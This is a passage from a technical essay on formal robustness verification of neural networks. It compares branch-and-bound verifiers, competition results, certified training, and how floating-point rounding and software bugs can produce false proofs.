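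Davis and colleagues give no subproblem counts. If the time fell in proportion to the count, a 22% reduction would equal removing about a third of one level of splitting.

### A tighter bound for a different kind of perturbation

SDP-CROWN reduces the number of subproblems by tightening the bound. It is designed for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, so the input region is a ball instead of a box. α-CROWN and β-CROWN bound each neuron's input separately, which amounts to enclosing the ball in a box. In 3,072 dimensions, the corners of that box are 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

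SDP-CROWN avoids much of this error by using semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, to derive linear bounds that hold over a ball or an ellipsoid. But multiplying by a weight matrix tilts the ellipsoid, and the original method encloses the tilted ellipsoid in an upright one, which can be much larger. Chiu and colleagues' 2026 version keeps the tilted shape. The exact calculation would require checking a condition on a large, dense matrix, so they use a stricter condition that a GPU can check quickly.

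The table shows the share of test images each method verified. The methods with branching had 150 seconds per image.

| Network | Radius | β-CROWN | Original SDP-CROWN | 2026 version, no branching | 2026 version, branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 16.5% | 81.5% | 84% | 84.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 0% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

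On the two MNIST networks, the new bound proves almost everything without splitting. From the smaller network to the larger, the share of images verified drops by only two percentage points with the new method but falls to zero with β-CROWN. This is consistent with a gain that grows with network size. However, there are only two networks, and both were specially trained so that their outputs respond weakly to changes in the input. β-CROWN's share was also already low on the smaller network, and the share of images verified doesn't show how many subproblems β-CROWN would have needed.

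### Does the saving widen with network size?

Davis and colleagues' Marabou results are a more direct test, because three of their MNIST networks have the same width but different depths. Each network had 500 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Lookahead ran on top of two existing rules for choosing splits.

| Hidden layers of 256 neurons | BaBSR rule | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact rule | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
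|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| 4 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| 6 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The gain does not clearly grow with depth. As the network gets deeper, the change goes from −1 to +5 to +6 with BaBSR, and from +2 to −3 to 0 with pseudo-impact.

The paper also times one easy problem and one hard one. Lookahead made the easy problem about eleven times slower to solve and the hard one eight times faster. This shows that lookahead's overhead matters less in long runs, but the two problems come from different benchmarks, so comparing them reveals little about how solving time grows with network size.

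The effect of some of these methods can be calculated exactly for the odd-number network described earlier. Lookahead can't help because the network's inputs are interchangeable, so all choices are equally good. Clipping can close each branch at most one step sooner. At best, that reduces the number of subproblems from 705,432 to 184,756 with 21 inputs, and from 601 million to 155 million with 31. The reduction is about 74% in both cases, so the growth rate stays the same.

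General integer-programming cuts could do far better on this network. Splitting on whether more than half of the inputs are positive gives a bound of 1 in both cases, and a solver can turn an inequality that holds in both cases of such a split into a cut. That one cut could replace millions of subproblems. BICCOS would struggle to find it, because it derives each cut from a single closed branch. With 31 inputs, even the shortest cut from an ordinary closed branch involves 16 neurons and excludes one pattern in 65,536. So cuts can change the growth rate in principle, but the ones that do so here are the kind that GCP-CROWN could not get for large networks.

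### Two benchmarks, two years apart

Comparing one tool's results over time on the same hardware is another way to measure algorithmic progress. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list α,β-CROWN as running on a machine with an A10G GPU, and Ladner and colleagues list the same machine in 2026. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks kept their names and their 100-second limit. α,β-CROWN already included BICCOS in 2024 and added Clip-and-Verify in 2025.

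| Benchmark | Year | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2024 | 117 | 32 | 51 | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2026 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 2024 | 131 | 43 | 26 | 87.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 2026 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 88.5% |

The tool solved 14 more problems out of 400. But the images may have differed between the two years, because the benchmarks select them at random. α,β-CROWN found five fewer counterexamples on TinyImageNet in 2026, which would be odd if the images had not changed, though stricter rules for accepting counterexamples that year might explain some of the difference. With 200 different images each year, chance alone could easily move the solved share by three or four points. The results are therefore compatible with modest progress or none.

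The results suggest that a 96% reduction is not typical of these problems. If α,β-CROWN had needed 96% fewer subproblems on every problem, and each subproblem had taken about as long to bound, it would probably have solved more than 14 extra problems.

Progress was much clearer on the vision transformers. With the same GPU and time limit, α,β-CROWN proved 84 of 200 properties in 2024 and 123 in 2026, a rise too large for the choice of images to explain. Better software can still greatly increase the number of properties proved on the same GPU, at least for architectures where verifiers initially proved a low share of them.

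### Do GPUs deserve the credit?

GPUs may have lowered the number of subproblems indirectly, by making better algorithms fast enough to use. Trying 90 extra bounds before a split, or tightening thousands of hidden ranges in every subproblem, is far more practical when the chip can do the work in parallel.

However, a method that lowers the growth rate must save time on any processor once networks are large enough, because its extra work per subproblem grows only polynomially with network size while the reduction in subproblems grows exponentially. A GPU can only reduce the network size at which the method starts to save time.

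In practice, running well on a GPU can determine whether anyone uses a method. Suppose a new method lowers c from 0.05 to 0.04 but takes 100 times as long per subproblem on a CPU. It takes as long as the original at 664 unstable neurons and is faster only above that. At 664 neurons it still has to bound 100 million subproblems, which would take about ten years at one-hundredth of the rate measured for β-CROWN on one CPU core. If a GPU reduced the slowdown per subproblem to a factor of two, the new method would match the original at 100 unstable neurons, where it has to bound 16 subproblems.

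The other interpretation is that these gains are algorithmic and would help on any processor. Lookahead supports this view. It increased the number of problems Marabou solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47 (57%), but helped α,β-CROWN solve only two more. Related ideas also work in Marabou. Shmuel and Katz's version, which tightens bounds by constraining a few chosen neurons jointly, solved 49% more queries. Elsaleh and colleagues made verification up to 1.9 times as fast by reusing closed branches across related problems, much as BICCOS does within one problem.

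Designing for GPUs may also have held back tighter methods that are harder to run in parallel. In theory, β-CROWN can tune the ranges of hidden neurons in every subproblem, but Clip-and-Verify notes that existing implementations fix these ranges at the start because there are so many neurons. GPU methods have also not made integer-programming solvers redundant, since α,β-CROWN still uses one on smaller networks.

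The evidence suggests that the gain from lookahead doesn't depend on a GPU. Clipping is harder to judge because the 880-fold advantage over Gurobi compares a specialised method on a GPU with a general solver, and a CPU could run the specialised method too. A useful experiment would be to find the best settings for each chip separately, then plot the number of subproblems against network size. If the best CPU settings left out clipping or cuts, and the gap between the curves widened as networks grew, that would be good evidence that the GPU had changed the growth seen in practice.

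### Training networks that are easier to verify

Unlike cuts, clipping and lookahead, certified training changes the network itself. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the correct class gets the highest score on each training image. Certified training also computes a guaranteed bound on the scores over a region around each image, often using intervals, and adjusts the weights to improve that bound.

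This tends to make neurons stable. The earlier neuron with forty inputs was unstable because its weighted sum ranged from −0.1 to 0.7. If training halves its weights and raises the bias to keep the sum at 0.3 for the original example, the range narrows to between 0.1 and 0.5, and the neuron becomes stable. But it now responds half as strongly to real differences between images, which is one reason accuracy can fall.

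Having fewer unstable neurons can slow the growth of the subproblem count with network size, and this effect would be the same on every chip. If 10% of a network's neurons are unstable and c is 0.05, the count doubles with every 200 neurons added, and a network of 6,000 neurons needs about a billion subproblems. If training reduces the unstable share to 1%, the count doubles with every 2,000 neurons, and the same network needs eight subproblems.

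It lasts only if the unstable share stays low as networks grow. The earlier width measurements are mixed, since timeouts more than doubled at a radius of 2/255 but did not rise at 8/255.

How a network is trained can also determine which methods work at all. Chiu and colleagues tested a simple bound that multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. On MNIST ConvLarge, which was trained to limit this stretching, the simple bound verified 77% of images in one second each, while β-CROWN verified none in 150 seconds. On the five networks trained without this limit, the simple bound verified no images.

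Certified training can greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. In the GPUPoly experiments, ResNet18 classified 823 of 1,000 test images correctly without certified training and 372 with it. Part of that loss comes from the large radius of 8/255, since the certified CNN-7 networks in the 2026 competition were also far less accurate at 8/255 than at 2/255.

A small amount of certified training may reduce accuracy much less. Brix and colleagues describe two vision transformers, one trained with a lightly weighted interval term, which was 62.2% accurate, and one trained without it, which was 59.8% accurate. The first also had a different design and was trained at a smaller radius, so the comparison doesn't show that the interval term didn't reduce accuracy. Certified training also produces a different network, so it can't help verify one that is already in use and can't be retrained.

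## Is a bound computed on a GPU still a proof?

The theorems behind CROWN and β-CROWN guarantee a valid lower bound on f in exact arithmetic, but a GPU rounds almost every number it computes. Rounding hardly matters if the computed bound is 0.5, but if it is 0.0000001, the exact bound might be negative, and the verifier would not have proved the property.

### Rounding and the order of addition

The standard 32-bit format stores a number to 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2 to the power 24), but only the even ones just above that. If a processor adds 1 to 16,777,216, it rounds the result back to 16,777,216 because the format cannot hold 16,777,217.

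Suppose a program has to add 16,777,216 and a thousand ones. If it starts with the large number and adds the ones one at a time, the total stays at 16,777,216. If it adds the ones first, it gets 1,000 and then the correct total, 16,778,216.

A simple CPU program adds terms in a fixed order. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and combines their partial sums, and the split can depend on the chip, the software library and the batch size. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that are deliberately sensitive to the order of addition. On one GPU, one such network classified 0.11% of handwritten digits correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

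### The ideal network and the program that runs

Rounding affects verification in two places. The verifier rounds its own calculations, so its bound may be wrong even for the ideal network, meaning the mathematical function in exact arithmetic. The deployed network also rounds, so it computes a slightly different function from the ideal one. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would fix only the first problem.

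A verifier could correctly prove that a function has a property in exact arithmetic, and the program that computes the function could still violate it. For example, in exact arithmetic, a larger input to the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never gives a smaller output. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that this fails in 32-bit code, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994.

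### How the tools handle rounding

GPUPoly replaces each coefficient with an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. If it added the thousand ones separately to 16,777,216, the upper end would rise by 2 at each step, giving an interval from 16,777,216 to 16,779,216, which contains the exact total. This protection doubles GPUPoly's memory use and more than doubles its arithmetic.

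Rounding outwards always encloses the exact result, but it can miss what another order of addition would produce. If the verifier adds the ones first, nothing needs rounding, so its interval is the single number 16,778,216. A deployed program that adds in the other order gets 16,777,216, which is outside that interval. GPUPoly therefore also widens the terms of every sum to the next representable number, and Müller and colleagues state that the result covers every rounding mode and order of operations. That claim may be too strong, because Szász and colleagues prove that a widening technique from the same 2004 paper by Miné can still miss results from other orders, although they did not test GPUPoly itself.

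In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when the tool runs on a CPU. PyRAT can also use a GPU for larger networks, but they don't claim floating-point soundness for that mode.

α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit format has 53 significant binary digits, which makes each relative rounding error about 500 million times smaller. But α,β-CROWN does not calculate how large the total error could be. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists it among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Strictly speaking, a positive bound from α,β-CROWN is a proof only if the rounding error is smaller than the bound, and the tool doesn't check this.

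### What it costs to allow for rounding

Murray measured how much rounding-safe verification lowers the certification rate on five image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool certified. The third column gives results for a modified GPUPoly that computes its bounds in 64 bits but allows for most of the rounding in a 32-bit network.

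| Dataset | GPUPoly, 64-bit network and bounds | GPUPoly, 32-bit network, 64-bit bounds | GPUPoly, 32-bit network and bounds | Murray's method, ignoring rounding | Murray's method, 32-bit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 35.95 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 | 75.37 | 75.01 |
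| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 71.25 | 70.06 |

At 64 bits, GPUPoly lost no certificates by allowing for rounding. In its 32-bit mode, it lost nearly all its certificates on four of the five networks. Computing the bounds in 64 bits recovered some, but on three networks most of the loss remained because it came from GPUPoly's allowance for rounding in the network itself.

Murray's method loses less because it accounts for the network's rounding once, at the output. It certifies an image when

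margin > L·ε + E,

where the margin is the score of the predicted class minus that of a competing class, L is the most the margin can change per unit of change in the input, and E bounds the effect of rounding over the whole region. GPUPoly instead adds an allowance to every multiplication, and these allowances compound from layer to layer. Murray's method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop CPU, while the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 on an A10 GPU.

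The comparison favours Murray's method because the networks were trained in a way designed for this kind of certificate. Chiu and colleagues' test of a similar bound, described earlier, certified nothing on networks without such training. The two tools also certify different regions, so the losses within each tool are more informative than the differences between the tools.

The loss from rounding also grows with network size. On a physics dataset, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points of the test set. Measuring the network's rounding errors in advance, with a 64-bit run, kept the loss to at most 1.4 points.

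*TAO* (2025) bounds rounding errors across devices one operation at a time and describes carrying such bounds through a whole deep network as impractical. Murray's results show that doing so can work for dense networks with up to twelve hidden layers, but those networks are far smaller than VGG-16.

### Has rounding ever caused a false proof?

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found that MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on an integer-programming solver, had produced false proofs. They dimmed images until MIPVerify could only just prove them robust, then searched for counterexamples using five implementations of the same network, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. They found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases.

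The success rate was about 26% on both kinds of chip, so the GPU was no less reliable overall. The algorithm mattered more than the chip. Winograd convolution, a fast GPU method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 49 GPU cases. These rates don't apply to ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove.

CROWN could not prove any of the dimmed images, so its looser bounds protected it from the same mistake. Jia and Rinard made it err only by building a special network. Branch and bound removes some of this protection, because it stops tightening each bound once the bound passes zero. With hundreds of thousands of subproblems, some bounds may be barely positive. Requiring every bound to exceed a small threshold would help with ordinary networks, but Jia and Rinard warn that no fixed threshold is guaranteed to work, because an attacker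 can design a network with larger errors.

Murray tested a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. On three ordinary image classifiers, a search found no false certificates at the usual radii, and for 32-bit networks it found them only at radii of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the weights to amplify rounding, which reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. After that change, at least 24 of the 9,549 MNIST certificates were false, as were at least 204 (2.5%) on Fashion MNIST and at least 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10.

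Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on four malicious networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of arithmetic. Every configuration failed on at least two networks. β-CROWN failed on three, whether it ran in 64 bits on a GPU or in either precision on a CPU. One of the networks that every verifier failed on did not misbehave in any tested environment, but it could in others.

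The evidence suggests that rounding error is a serious problem when the network comes from an untrusted source, but a small one for ordinary networks with large margins.

A more direct approach is to verify the network's code, which can specify the number format and the order of operations. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 short C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. About one in five of the answers they returned was therefore wrong, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

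### Ordinary bugs

Bugs in a verifier's code can also produce false proofs. They are hard to notice on difficult problems, where nobody knows the right answer. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test regions that each contain a known counterexample, so any proof that a network is correct throughout one of them is false. They trained small networks to misclassify one chosen point in a region while resisting attacks on the rest of it. They kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks.

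| Verifier | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average-pooling bug |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average-pooling bug |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average-pooling bug |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average-pooling bug |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Unknown |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its average. The library auto_LiRPA, which both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use, computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, and silently returned wrong bounds when it didn't. This was not a rounding error, so more precise arithmetic would not have helped. The developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it used Gurobi. The zeros are slightly weaker evidence than they look, because PyRAT and the 2024 version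 of Marabou did not support the transformer networks, where the 2023 version made 19 of its errors.

SoundnessBench is now also a competition benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues note that every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so a claimed proof probably indicated a bug.

The 2026 competition's error counts combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples and do not separate rounding errors from bugs. Agate had 955 errors, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and SuperSimple 14. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. SuperSimple and nnenum ran on the CPU machine, so avoiding the GPU did not prevent errors.

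### When does a counterexample count?

Rounding can also make a counterexample doubtful. Earlier competitions accepted an input as a counterexample even if it only came within a small tolerance of violating the property. Suppose the tolerance is 0.0001 and the true minimum of f is 0.00005, so the property f > 0 holds. One tool could correctly prove the property while another received credit for contradicting it with an input where f = 0.00005.

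Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides other tools' claims of a proof. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the counterexample is classed as "correct with tolerance". It still earns full points, but the organisers cannot use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

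Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a borderline counterexample can no longer turn a valid proof into an error. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also involves rounding, so a different program or chip might classify some borderline cases differently. Using the same software every time makes the decision repeatable but doesn't guarantee that it is mathematically correct.

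### Will newer accelerators help?

AI training tolerates low precision well, and chip makers have concentrated on low-precision arithmetic. The table compares Nvidia's approximate peak rates for two data-centre GPUs, in trillions of operations per second. The A100's 4-bit and 8-bit figures are for whole-number arithmetic, while the B300's are for floating point.

| Precision | A100 (2020) | B300 (2025) | Change |
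|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1,248 | 13,500 | 11 times as fast |
| 8-bit | 624 | 4,500 | 7 times as fast |
| 32-bit | 19.5 | 75 | 4 times as fast |
| 64-bit | 9.7 | 1.2 | 87% slower |

A verifier that needs 32-bit arithmetic gains much less from these chips than AI training does, and one that needs 64-bit arithmetic may lose speed. The A10G in the competition's GPU machine runs 64-bit arithmetic at 1/64 of its 32-bit rate, while a CPU typically runs it at half. The competition's CPU machine would therefore have about five times the GPU's peak rate in 64-bit arithmetic.

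Sound results at low precision are scarce. Murray's method gives useful bounds only if the number of inputs to each layer, multiplied by the largest relative rounding error, is below 1. In 16-bit arithmetic that error is 1/2,048, so the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 network give 1.5, which is too high. The method could run on the other networks but certified no images, and the modified GPUPoly also certified none. In a common 8-bit format the error is 1/16, so even 16 inputs would be too many. These limits assume that the chip also adds in low precision. Many accelerators multiply in low precision but add in 32 bits, which reduces the error, but Murray leaves that case to future work.

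Networks that use only whole numbers are an exception, because whole-number addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits the format. Jia and Rinard note that verification of binarised networks, an extreme case, is already sound and complete. But that concerns the arithmetic in the network being verified, and no one appears to have demonstrated a verifier that itself uses 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic to compute sound bounds for an ordinary network.

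Low precision might still help with tuning. Every permitted α and β gives a valid bound, so rounding errors made while choosing them can loosen the bound but cannot make it false. A verifier could tune α and β in 8 bits, then compute the final bound in 64 bits with outward rounding. With 20 tuning steps per subproblem, as in the β-CROWN experiments, most of the arithmetic could run at the faster rate, if 8-bit gradients still lead to good slopes.
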